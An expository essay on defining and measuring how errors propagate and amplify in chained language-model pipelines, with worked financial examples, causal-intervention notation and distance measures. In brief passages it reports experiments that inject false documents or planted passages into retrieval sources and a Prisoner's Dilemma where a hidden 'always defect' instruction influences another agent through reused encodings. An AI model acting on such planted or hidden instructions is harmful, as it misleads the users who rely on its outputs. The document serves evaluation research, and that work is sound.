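# Defining and measuring error propagation and amplification in chained language-model pipelines

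## What a chained pipeline is and what a definition has to fix

A chained language-model pipeline is a program that splits a task into steps and passes the text from each step to the next. Most steps are calls to a large language model, a neural network that generates text in response to written instructions. Other steps fetch documents or run ordinary code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call such a fixed sequence a workflow, as distinct from an agent, which chooses its next action as it goes. Each step works from what earlier steps wrote, so a mistake near the start can change everything after it, an effect called error propagation.

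In a small financial pipeline, an extractor reads a company's filing and notes this year's revenue, 110, and last year's, 100. An analyst computes growth of 10% from the note, and a writer puts that figure into a sentence for a client. If only the 110 in the note is changed to 120, the analyst does the arithmetic correctly and gets 20%, and the writer reports 20%. Both have passed on an inherited error, meaning one that is there because the input was already wrong. If the extractor had misread a correct filing, that would have been a fresh error.

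Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a similar pipeline on real company filings. A Researcher extracts figures, an Analyst computes year-on-year changes, a Writer produces a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks it for consistency. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold enters the pipeline as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the Writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruptions, and the Reviewer, which has no access to the filing, approves the report.

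### Stages, states and kernels

Call each step a stage, and call everything that later stages can read at a given point the state. Write $S_0$ for the state before the first stage (here the filing) and $S_k$ for the state after stage $k$. Each stage has a kernel $K_k$, a rule that gives, for every state the stage might receive, the probability of every state it might leave behind. A pipeline of $n$ stages is then

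$$S_k \sim K_k(\,\cdot \mid S_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n.$$

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* for a model that rephrases a sentence, or translates it out and back, up to fifty times in a row. Every step of such a chain uses the same kernel. When they alternate prompts or models, the kernel changes from step to step. It normally changes in a pipeline too, because the extractor and the analyst have different instructions and perhaps different models.

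Two stages combine by summing over everything the state between them could have been:

$$P(S_2 = s \mid S_0 = s_0) = \sum_{u} K_1(u \mid s_0)\, K_2(s \mid u).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extractor notes 110 with probability 0.95 and 120 with probability 0.05, and that the analyst computes growth correctly from whatever the note contains with probability 0.98 and otherwise writes some third figure. The chance of a reported growth of 20% is then 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. If 120 is put into the note by hand, the chance is 0.98. This second probability measures only what happens after the extractor's step, whereas 0.049 also depends on how often the extractor errs.

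A stage may produce different texts when run twice on the same input. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it predicts, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Some variation remains even when the temperature is set to zero. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab as saying that the main cause is that the number of requests the server processes together varies with its load.

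Outputs can still vary often between runs when the temperature is zero and the random seed is fixed. In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) sent each of 500 inputs three times through a commercial conversational pipeline under these settings. Counting even slight differences, at least one stage's output differed in 92.4% of the pairs of runs on the same input. Testers who run the model themselves can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for serving models. A deterministic stage still has a kernel, which assigns probability 1 to a single output for each input.

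So comparing one run with 110 in the note to one run with 120 shows very little, because the two final texts might well have differed even with the same note. The corruption changes the distribution of final texts, so propagation has to be defined in terms of that distribution.

### What belongs in the state

The equation for $S_k$ holds only if $S_{k-1}$ contains everything that stage $k$ can read. Geng and colleagues explicitly assume that each call sees only the prompt template and the current text. Many pipelines violate this assumption. If the analyst can open the filing as well as the note, the state has to include both. The analyst's answers will be distributed differently when the note gives 120 and the filing gives 110 than when both give 120, so no single kernel on notes can describe the analyst.

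The fix is to widen the state to the pair (note, filing). *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an early paper that treats chains of model calls as probabilistic programs over strings, similarly uses buffer nodes in its diagrams to join all the text so far. Nilayam and Nayak draw pipelines as graphs, in which each node turns its parents' outputs into a distribution over its own outputs, and they unroll loops into repeated copies. The chain notation still fits these branching or looping pipelines if the state keeps every output that a later stage can read.

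What an experiment measures depends heavily on whether the state includes the source. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, each agent receives only its predecessor's text, so it cannot check a wrong figure against the source. If the state includes the filing, the analyst can notice that 120 should be 110, but may not. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies single handoffs in which the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct the message, and finds that its answers still shift towards the specific wrong answer in that message. Access to the source makes recovery possible, but how often it happens has to be measured.

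A log of the messages also misses part of the state in systems where one agent reuses the internal encodings that another agent computed from the text it read. Systems that re-encode the text at every call do not have this problem. Bai and Eisner (2025), in *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography*, tested such reuse with two agents, Alice and Bob, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player privately chooses to cooperate or defect. Alice had a private instruction to always defect. Bob cooperated in 72.8% of games when the system re-encoded Alice's messages as plain text, and in 46.7% when he received the encodings computed while her private instruction was in view. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with her secret, since reusing encodings also reduced Bob's cooperation when Alice's instruction was to always cooperate (from 87.7% to 78.2%).

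### Three effects that share a name

Writers on pipelines use "compounding", "accumulation" and "amplification" rather freely, for at least three different effects.

Fresh errors add up. If each of $n$ stages errs with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them errs is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses this expression as an upper bound on the error of a chain. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.226 for 5 steps, 0.401 for 10 and 0.642 for 20. For the extractor, analyst and writer, it would be 0.143. It would also be 0.143 for three unrelated jobs that passed nothing to each other, so the formula does not describe how an error in one step affects later steps.

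An error can also persist. Persistence is how often later stages are still wrong because of an earlier wrong state. Theorists often assume a value for it. For instance, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) assumes that a call is right with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ when its input is right, and that errors are "absorbing", meaning that a chain never recovers from one.

Singh and Pawar's measurements do not fit that assumption very well. They altered 346 figures after the first stage of a pipeline without checks and found 96.8% of them present after that stage, 92.2% after the second, 65.9% after the third and 60.7% at the end. (The initial 3.2% gap comes from mismatched units in the matching procedure.) I would not read the whole decline as recovery, because the count depends on matching numbers to within 2%. A report that dropped the altered figure but kept a growth rate derived from it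 could be counted as error-free.

*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review papers, illustrates the difference between fresh and inherited errors in its error analysis of a multi-step pipeline. In one of the pipeline's two paths, the later step had an error rate of 31.41% when the earlier output was clean and 47.45% when it was imperfect. But only 15.73% of the words in error at the later step came from entries with an earlier problem, because most entries had none. Inherited errors were real but made up a small part of the total. The 16-point gap may also overstate propagation, since entries with errors at the earlier step may simply be harder.

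Finally, an error can get larger. Measuring this requires a measure of size, which a right-or-wrong score does not provide. In the example, revenue changes from 110 to 120 and revenue growth from 10% to 20%, and comparing the sizes of these two errors requires a common scale. The total error can also grow because one error causes others. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models this within a single text, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). If every token depends on all earlier ones, each deviation adds to the drift at every later position. If each token depends only on a limited window of earlier ones, each deviation's total contribution has a ceiling.

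A pipeline can show one of these effects without the others. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) bounds the total influence of any single error by a constant independent of the number of steps. It separately bounds how far the distortion accumulated over $T$ steps can exceed its expected value, and this bound grows with the square root of $T$. A long run can therefore end up badly wrong even if no single error has much effect.

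Some published claims blur this difference. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that errors in chains of agents "accumulate and become amplified", but the accompanying proposition is about the event that at least one agent errs, which concerns fresh errors. Reid and colleagues describe an initial error as amplified at each step. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, the purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units, and other agents rearrange the factory and book trucks. The wrong number stays the same throughout, while the money the company commits because of it grows. Researchers can reasonably measure that growth, provided they state that this is what they are measuring.

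### The choices behind a single number

"This pipeline amplifies errors" is therefore not yet a claim that anyone can check. Whoever makes it has to settle the following.

- The corruption. Changing 110 to 120 in the note is one corruption. Changing it to 111, changing last year's figure, or changing the filing itself are others, and the analyst may handle each of them differently.
- The comparison. The natural partner of the run with 120 is a run on the same task with 110 in the note and everything else equal. Comparing the final text with the correct answer instead would also count the writer's fresh errors.
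- The distance. Revenue comes in money, growth in percentage points and the client's sentence in words. The choice of scale can decide whether an error appears to grow or shrink.
- Average or worst case. With last year's revenue at 100, the corruption turns growth of 10% into 20%. Had last year's revenue been 50, it would have turned 120% into 140%. An average over many companies and a maximum over them answer different needs, and an average also depends on which companies are in the sample.
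- The stages covered. A measurement at the analyst would pick up the change from 10% to 20%. If the writer's sentence is "revenue showed double-digit growth" in both runs, a measurement at the end of the pipeline would find nothing. The starting stage matters too: *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traces most of the failures from which its pipelines never recovered to the plan written in the very first step, so a test that corrupts only later stages would have missed them.

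## Choosing the corruption and the run to compare it with

Let $X_i$ stand for the text that stage $i$ adds to the state. Propagation from stage $i$ to a later stage $j$ is the distance between two distributions of $X_j$: the one that results when an experimenter sets $X_i$ to a corrupted value $x'$, and the one that results when the experimenter sets it to a reference value $x$. In symbols,

$$\Delta_{i \to j}(x, x') = D\big(P(X_j \mid do(X_i = x')),\; P(X_j \mid do(X_i = x))\big),$$

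where $D$ is some distance between distributions. The notation $do(X_i = x)$, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone has put $x$ in place regardless of what stage $i$ would have written. The task, the rest of the state after stage $i$ and all later kernels stay the same.

The analyst in the financial pipeline is right with probability 0.98 whatever the note contains. Suppose one note is set to 120 and another to 110, and the analyst's errors produce the same figures with the same probabilities in both cases, none of them right for either note. The total variation distance between the analyst's two output distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event) is then 0.98.

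### Setting a value and observing it

Someone who has only logs cannot set $X_i$. They can select the runs in which stage $i$ was wrong and count how often stage $j$ was wrong too, but those runs may differ from the others in more than $X_i$.

Suppose that half of the questions a pipeline receives are easy and half are hard. Two stages each err with probability 0.1 on an easy question and 0.5 on a hard one, and the second stage ignores what the first one wrote. Then

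$$P(\text{2 wrong} \mid \text{1 wrong}) = \frac{0.5 \cdot 0.1^2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5^2}{0.3} \approx 0.43,$$

$$P(\text{2 wrong} \mid \text{1 right}) = \frac{0.5 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.24.$$

The logs show a gap of 19 percentage points, but none of it comes from propagation. If an experimenter overwrites the first answer, the second stage will be wrong in 30% of runs whether the new answer is right or wrong. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning that it causes errors at both stages, as it may in *CoCoReviewBench*. Confounding can also hide propagation. If the pipeline sends hard questions to a stronger model at the second stage, errors at the first stage will tend to be followed by correct answers at the second.

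Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, uses conditional frequencies of this kind in the theory behind an error detector called CHARM. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model fetches documents and answers from them. Mishra's pipeline has five stages, from formulating a query to composing the answer. The propagation probability between adjacent stages is how often a detected error at the earlier stage is accompanied by an error score above 0.15 at the later one. Mishra concedes that this treats co-occurrence as evidence of propagation, and calls distinguishing the two an open problem. Subtracting the frequency of later errors after a clean earlier stage would help a little, since it removes the errors that the later stage makes anyway, but it would still leave the 19 points in the example above.

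The threshold of 0.15 also means different things at different stages. For retrieval and tool calls, the error score is one minus the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the output follows from what the first stage returned. For reasoning and synthesis, it is one minus the similarity between the output and the correct final answer. A sound intermediate step could therefore score above 0.15 just because it is worded quite differently from the final answer. Mishra acknowledges that the early and late scales may not be comparable, and compares the sizes of errors only among stages of the same type. Comparing the two scores therefore cannot show whether an error grew between retrieval and reasoning.

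### Injected errors and the model's own

When experimenters inject an error, they know where it is and what it contains, and they can put it into as many runs as needed. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use a model to make a minimal, fluent edit to a text. For factual errors, the edit changes a concrete entity, relation, date or quantity and leaves unrelated content alone. Mishra's injections vary more. They include a false document in place of the top-ranked one, a misleading cue ahead of the reasoning stage's context, passages planted in the knowledge base, and the removal of hedging words such as "possibly". Removing hedging words changes no facts, so the size of that corruption would be zero under a distance that compares only facts.

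A pipeline may treat its own mistakes differently from errors inserted deliberately. An extractor that misreads a table may copy the figure from the neighbouring column. An analyst who checks the filing will find that figure and may accept it, but won't find an invented figure such as 120. Results for one kind of error therefore may not hold for the other.

Mishra examined 50 runs that had failed without any injection. CHARM flagged 38, and manual inspection of those found signs of a cascade in 34 and unrelated errors at separate stages in 4. In the remaining 12, the error arose only at the final stage. So about a third of the failures were not cascades, although the sample is small and the inspection involved no intervention. Mishra also checked that each injection in a set of 200 artificial cases had produced a detectable cascade. This makes the set suitable for testing a detector but unsuitable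 for estimating how often errors propagate.

Interventions can use real errors. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for finding the step that caused a failure, draws a fresh output for one step from the same model under the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, which it calls intervention as opposed to correlation. Every value it tries is one the step could have produced. An experimenter can do the same for error propagation by drawing many outputs, keeping the wrong ones and inserting them into otherwise identical runs. With an error rate of 5%, this takes about twenty draws per error. The errors will come mostly from hard tasks, because the model fails more often on them. This doesn't confound the comparison, since both runs are on the same task, but the resulting average describes mainly hard tasks.

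Deleting a step is different from corrupting it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, defines the effect of an event as the utility of the original run minus the utility of a run without that event. An analyst with an empty note may go to the filing or refuse to answer, while an analyst whose note gives a plausible 120 has no obvious reason to do either. Deletion therefore measures how much the pipeline depends on the note, but is a poor guide to the effect of a wrong note.

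### A correct reference or an unperturbed one

The reference value $x$ can be a correct output or whatever the stage produces without intervention. Yu and colleagues use the latter, so their reference run need not be correct. Their paired runs share the same task, model configuration and workflow.

The reference run, which has no injected error, often gave a wrong answer itself. In one workflow with the model Qwen2.5-14B, its accuracy was only 0.38. On the other 62% of questions, accuracy could not fall, whatever the injection did to the text, and the injected error could even correct the answer by chance. A distance between the two outputs would show a change whether the injection made the output better or worse, so Yu and colleagues also score separately how serious the errors in each output are.

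With a correct reference, the comparison isolates what being wrong costs. Someone then has to supply the correct output. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, take theirs from a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They study a customer-service pipeline in which four calls rewrite the customer's message, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. They replace one call's output with the second model's version and run everything after it again. A third model judges the severity $s_i$ of the error at each stage, from 0 to just under 1, and the total failure score is

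$$F = -\sum_i \log(1 - s_i).$$

Over 500 tasks, the replacement lowered $F$ by an average of 1.018 at the tool-choosing call, 0.817 at the planner, 0.589 at the reply writer and 0.357 at the message rewriter. These figures include the severity at the replaced stage itself as well as any propagation. The reply writer comes last, so its 0.589 includes no effect on later stages. An experimenter measuring propagation should leave the replaced stage's own score out of the sum.

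A second model's output also differs in wording, format and level of detail from what the pipeline's own model would have written, and those differences may also affect later stages. Correcting only the wrong figure in the stage's own text avoids this problem. That is easy for the 120 in the note, but a bad plan may be impossible to fix without rewriting most of the text.

Setting a stage's output also differs from changing its prompt, which alters the kernel for every input. Yoon and Kim tried both on the tool-choosing call, with GPT-4o mini as the base model. Inserting the correct output lowered $F$ by 2.007 on the test tasks, but adding five examples of corrected mistakes to the prompt raised $F$ by 0.243. They suspect that later stages have adapted to the usual errors of earlier ones, but call their evidence preliminary.

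### Total and direct effects

After changing the note to 120, an experimenter can measure the total effect by re-running every later stage, or the direct effect by re-running only the last stage and keeping the intermediate stages' outputs from the reference run. The direct effect excludes any effect that passes through the intermediate stages.

Suppose the writer reads both the note and the analyst's text. For the total effect, the writer receives revenue of 120 and growth of 20%. For the direct effect, the writer receives revenue of 120 and growth of 10%. If the writer can read only the analyst's text, the direct effect is zero by construction.

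Here are invented probabilities that the final report gives a wrong growth figure. In the two middle rows, the inputs conflict, and the writer sometimes recomputes growth from the note.

| Revenue in the note | Growth from the analyst | Probability of a wrong growth figure |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 120 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 110 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 120 | 20% | 0.98 |

If the analyst always calculates correctly, the total effect is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 and the direct effect is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. The rest, 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58, is the indirect effect, which runs through the analyst. One could equally measure the indirect effect with the note left at 110, which gives 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, but then the direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.86. The two versions agree only if the effect of the analyst's figure does not depend on what the note contains. Anyone who publishes a split into direct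 and indirect effects should therefore state which version they used.

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) applies the same split to components inside a single model, and treats a small direct effect as a sign that the intermediate component captures most of the influence. Yoon and Kim apply it to whole calls. They replace everything before a stage with correct outputs, and compare a run in which the stage responds to the cleaner input with a run in which it keeps its old output. Letting the tool-choosing call respond lowered $F$, which again includes that call's own score, by 1.014 on average, and by more than 0.05 in 491 of 500 tasks. They label a stage an "amplifier" on a task if letting it respond raises $F$ by more than 0.05, which means that the stage's response to better input made the result worse. This label is unrelated to a gain above one. It applied to the planner in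 40 tasks.

Yoon and Kim also point out that a held output can be inconsistent with the new text before it. The second row of the table is an example, because a note with 120 and a correct analyst would never produce growth of 10%. Direct effects are useful for finding the route an error takes, but the total effect is the right quantity for measuring the damage an error would do in normal operation.

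Measuring a total effect requires actual runs. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of a failed run, keeps the earlier steps unchanged and re-executes the later ones. Where it can't re-execute them, it predicts the outcome, so the prediction replaces the kernels whose behaviour the experiment was supposed to measure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), as its title indicates, rejects such predictions as a basis for claims about what caused a failure.

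### One stage's input or a shared source

Changing 110 to 120 in the filing is a different experiment from changing it in the note. An analyst who can open the filing may catch a corrupted note by comparing the two. If the filing itself is corrupted, that comparison won't reveal the error, because the extractor will copy 120 into the note and both documents will contain the same number.

Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters on HotpotQA, a question set that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ran three Qwen models in six multi-agent workflows, including a plain sequence, a parallel vote, a debate and a mesh. Under shared exposure, which they call "common", every agent that reads the shared input receives the same false information, while under local exposure only one agent does. Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points under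 shared exposure, depending on the model, and by about 2 to 4 points under local exposure. Shared exposure was worse in every combination of model and workflow.

The largest model, Qwen3.5-122B, had the highest accuracy without injection in every configuration, yet still lost 21 to 33 points under shared exposure. The size of the loss also depended on the workflow. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in the mesh, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in a workflow with feedback rounds.

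Shared exposure delivers the error to many agents at once, so they would all be misled even if they never exchanged a message. Its larger figure is therefore not evidence that agents pass errors on to each other very readily. The shared error is a common cause, like the hard question in the earlier example, except that the experimenter introduced it. Local exposure comes closer to measuring transmission between agents, and its small effect suggests that agents with clean input often outweigh or correct the misled one. The same edit would probably do more harm in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, where each agent sees only its predecessor's text and no clean copy remains downstream.

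Shared exposure is the right test for a poisoned database or a faulty document that every stage reads, and local exposure for a single stage that makes a mistake. (Yu and colleagues also use paired runs of both kinds to fit a model that predicts the final effect from the responses of single agents.)

### Shared or independent random seeds

A random seed fixes the random numbers used to sample a model's output. The reference run and the perturbed run can use the same seed or different ones. This choice does not affect the distribution of $X_j$ in either run, but it changes the distance between paired outputs.

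Suppose the writer uses "rose" or "grew" with probability ½ each, whatever the note contains. The distribution of verbs is then identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so the note has no effect on the choice of verb. But the verbs differ in half of the pairs if the runs use independent seeds, and never differ if they share seeds. An experimenter who reports the average distance between paired outputs as "propagation" will therefore get either 0.5 or 0 for the same pipeline and corruption, depending on the seeds.

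One inequality holds however the runs are paired:

$$D_{TV}\big(P(X_j \mid do(X_i = x')),\, P(X_j \mid do(X_i = x))\big) \le P(X_j' \neq X_j),$$

where $X_j'$ and $X_j$ are the outputs of the perturbed and the reference run. If only 3% of pairs differ, the total variation distance is at most 0.03. A high share of differing pairs proves little, since different texts may simply be two samples from the same distribution.

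Shared seeds can greatly reduce the number of pairs of runs needed to estimate a small difference in error rates. Suppose the final answer is wrong with probability 0.30 in the reference condition and 0.34 in the perturbed one. With independent seeds, the difference within each pair has a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.434, so a standard error of one percentage point requires about 4,340 pairs. In the best case for shared seeds, the outcome differs in only 4% of pairs, and the perturbed run is the wrong one in all of them. The variance is then 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.038, and about 380 pairs are enough. Yu and colleagues compared workflows at a temperature of 0.7, where unperturbed runs also differ from each other, so the falls of 2 to 4 points need averaging over far more runs than the falls of 16 to 27.

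Real pipelines will rarely reach the best case. The two prompts differ by at least the corrupted figure, and once the two texts diverge, the same random numbers select different words. Hosted models also vary in ways that no seed controls, as Nilayam and Nayak found with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. Several runs of each condition are therefore still necessary for each task.

### When logged runs can stand in for interventions

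Interventions cost extra runs, and many teams already have thousands of logged ones. The logs can replace an intervention if they record every common cause of $X_i$ and $X_j$. Writing $C$ for those recorded causes, one compares runs with the same $C$ and then averages:

$$P(X_j \mid do(X_i = x)) = \sum_c P(X_j \mid X_i = x, C = c)\, P(C = c).$$

In the example with easy and hard questions, the second stage is wrong 10% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, whatever the first stage did. The formula gives 0.30 for both values of $X_i$, so the false gap disappears. The formula works only if the logs record difficulty and include, for each level of difficulty, some runs where the first stage was right and some where it was wrong.

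Repeated runs of a pipeline on the same task can serve as a natural experiment, which gets around the missing label. If two runs gave stage $i$ exactly the same input state, the question is equally difficult in both, and any difference in $X_i$ comes from the randomness of that stage. The comparison fails if something outside the recorded state affects several stages, such as an update to a model or a search index between the runs. It also gives no information about errors that the stage did not make in any of the runs.

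Nilayam and Nayak estimate the sensitivity of each connection (the average ratio of the later distance to the earlier one) from logged pairs of runs with the same input. They state that the estimate is unbiased only if the stages feeding a node share no unmeasured cause, such as a shared user query. Some of this risk remains even when both runs in a pair use the same query, because an ambiguous query can make two stages vary more from run to run. If an analyst then pools pairs across queries, large distances at one stage will coincide with large distances at the other, even if neither stage affects the other.

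One of their results shows how much an analysis of logs alone can miss. They looked for the smallest change in a stage's output that sends the pipeline down a different path, for example to another tool. In the logs, they found such a threshold only for the planner, at 0.102 on their distance scale. But when they changed the output of an earlier stage that rewrites the user's query, 37.5% of pairs took different paths, against 12.9% in the logs, and the threshold for that stage was about 0.25. They call the second threshold an upper bound because they had few changes smaller than 0.4. The discrepancy need not be due to confounding, because the interventions were mostly large and the rewriter may seldom vary that much by itself.

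Nilayam and Nayak propose checking logged estimates against interventions on the connections where controlled changes are possible. A team with a long pipeline could do this on two or three stages, including at least one pair that reads the same source and one connection that looks harmless in the logs. For each, it would insert values of $X_i$ that the stage produced on that task, re-run everything downstream several times and compare the result with the logged estimate. If the values didn't come from the logs, a disagreement could be due to the size of the change rather than confounding.

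The check needs its own control. Some of Nilayam and Nayak's 3,183 intervened pairs set a field to the value it already had. The outputs in these pairs should differ by no more than the noise floor, which is the average distance between two outputs of the same stage without corruption. If they differ by more, the replay procedure itself is altering the runs. If they don't, and the logged and intervened estimates agree, the team has reason to trust the logs for similar connections. A connection whose stages share a source that none of the tested stages read would still need its own intervention.

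## Choosing what to compare: outputs, distributions or error scores

The definition of propagation does not specify which distance $D$ to use. In the financial pipeline, changing this year's revenue from 110 to 120 changes growth from 10% to 20%. The analyst's gain is the size of the change in growth divided by the size of the change in revenue, and three reasonable measures of size give three different gains.

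| Measure of size | Revenue | Growth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to the true value | 10/110 = 0.091 | 10/10 = 1 | 11 |
| Difference divided by the larger value | 10/120 = 0.083 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 6 |
| Changed or not | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The analyst's arithmetic is correct throughout. The gain of 11 comes from the subtraction in the growth formula, because an error of 10 is small next to revenue of 110 but as large as the difference between the two years. For revenue $r$ this year and $p$ last year, the gain measured by relative error is $r/(r-p)$. If last year's revenue were 50, the gain would be 110/60, or about 1.8. If last year's revenue were 110, true growth would be zero and the relative error would be undefined. Dividing by the larger value would still give a gain of 12.

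Relative error requires the true value, whereas the other two measures require only the two outputs. An experimenter can also compare the distributions the outputs come from.

### Distances between two outputs

The changed-or-not indicator works for any kind of output, but it treats a change from 110 to 111 like a change from 110 to 1,100. On free text it is nearly useless by itself, since two runs rarely produce the same words. Nilayam and Nayak therefore subtract the base rate. For pairs of runs that either differ or match at each stage, their occurrence-lift is

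$$P(\text{later stage differs} \mid \text{earlier differs}) - P(\text{later stage differs} \mid \text{earlier matches}).$$

In one commercial pipeline, the occurrence-lift was 0.994 from the query rewriter to document retrieval, but only 0.041 from the user-message classifier to the planner. The planner's output changed almost as often when the classification stayed the same as when it changed. The average distance ratios for these two connections, 1.13 and 0.86, are much closer. However, occurrence-lift is limited by how often the later stage's output changes anyway. If that happens in 90% of pairs, occurrence-lift cannot exceed 0.1.

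Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, usually divided by the length of the longer sequence. It suits short commands and ranked lists better than numbers because it ignores how far apart two numbers are. By this measure, "120" and "910" are both ⅓ away from "110".

For sets, the usual choice is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of all distinct elements that the two sets share. Two retrievals of 20 documents that share 15 have a distance of 1 − 15/25 = 0.4. In one of their analyses, Yu and colleagues apply it to sentences and divide the distance between an agent's outputs by the distance between its inputs. This ratio, the gain, depends on text length. If a figure changes in one sentence of a ten-sentence input, the input distance is 1 − 9/11 = 0.18. An agent that answers with a single sentence containing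 that figure has an output distance of 1, so the gain is 5.5. If it added nine unchanged sentences to its answer, the gain would be 1. The Jaccard distance also counts a harmlessly reworded sentence as a completely different one.

Embedding distance tolerates rewording better. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. But an embedding model may well place "revenue grew 10%" close to "revenue grew 20%", which differs in a single digit. Nilayam and Nayak warn that the cosine distance between two structured records is a very poor guide to whether one category in them has flipped.

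### Outputs with several fields

Many stages return a record with named fields. For these, Nilayam and Nayak choose a distance to suit each field and take a weighted sum:

$$d(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, d_k(x_k, y_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Categories get the changed-or-not indicator, sets the Jaccard distance, ordered lists an edit distance and text the cosine distance. Numbers get the difference divided by the larger absolute value, which is the measure that gave a gain of 6 above. (It can exceed 1 when the signs differ: between growth of 10% and −10% it is 2.)

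The weights affect the gain as much as the choice of distance does. Suppose the note has two equally weighted fields, this year's revenue and last year's, and the analyst returns only the growth rate. The change to 120 now has a size of 0.083/2 = 0.042, and the gain is 12. Adding the company's name to the note as a third field raises the gain to 18, although the analyst does the same calculation.

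Nilayam and Nayak suggest weighting each field by how later stages use it. Fields that determine which stage runs next get double weight, fields that only enter a later prompt get single weight, and fields that no later stage reads get none. Their experiments, however, weight all fields equally. A sum can hide a change in the field that matters most. In one cascade they describe, the rewriter's output changed by about 0.225, the retrieved documents by 0.367 and the planner's output by only 0.01, but the planner's change included a flipped category, and the run took a different path. A team using such a sum should report fields that control routing separately.

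### Distances between distributions

Suppose an experimenter sets the analyst's growth figure to 10% or 20%, and the writer can check it against the filing. If the figure is 10%, the writer reports 20% with probability 0.1 and 10% with probability 0.9. Call this distribution $P$. If the figure is 20%, the writer reports 20% with probability 0.7 and 10% with probability 0.3. Call this distribution $Q$.

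| Distance | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \sum_s \lvert Q(s) - P(s) \rvert$ | 0.60 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$ | $\sum_s Q(s) \ln \frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$ | 1.03 |
| Hellinger | $\sqrt{1 - \sum_s \sqrt{P(s)\,Q(s)}}$ | 0.46 |
| Wasserstein | Least average distance over which probability must move to turn $P$ into $Q$ | 6 percentage points |

If the total variation distance between the two distributions of reports is 0.6, someone who reads one report and guesses which of two equally likely figures the analyst supplied can be right at most (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the time. Total variation can't grow when two distributions pass through the same stage, which limits its use for measuring amplification.

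The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on direction. It is 1.03 for $Q$ from $P$ and 0.79 for $P$ from $Q$. If the writer never reported 20% after a correct figure, the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ would be infinite. This is a problem with injected errors, because the pipeline might never produce the injected value on its own. The Hellinger distance uses the same probabilities but stays between 0 and 1.

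*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) places these three in one family, the f-divergences. They compare the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each outcome and ignore how far apart the outcomes are. If the wrong figure were 11% instead of 20%, all three would stay the same, while the Wasserstein distance would fall from 6 percentage points to 0.6. But the Wasserstein distance requires a distance between outputs, so using it involves all the difficulties of choosing one.

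All of these are harder to use with long texts. If the experimenter collects twenty reports from each condition, all forty will probably differ, and the total variation distance between the observed frequencies will then be 1 even if the corruption had no effect. The experimenter can instead reduce each report to its growth figure, or average a distance between outputs over many pairs.

### Subtracting the noise floor

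An average over pairs also counts ordinary variation, such as the writer's random choice between "rose" and "grew". The correction subtracts the variation within each condition:

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,E\,d(X, Y) - E\,d(X, X') - E\,d(Y, Y').$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are outputs from reference runs, $Y$ and $Y'$ are outputs from perturbed runs, and all four are independent. Statisticians call this quantity the energy distance. For the verbs, it is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as it should be.

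For the reported growth figures, $d$ is in percentage points, and two reports that differ are 10 points apart. A reference and a perturbed report differ with probability 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66, so their average distance is 6.6. Two reference reports differ with probability 0.18, which gives an average distance of 1.8, and two perturbed reports differ with probability 0.42, which gives 4.2. The energy distance is 2 × 6.6 − 1.8 − 4.2 = 7.2.

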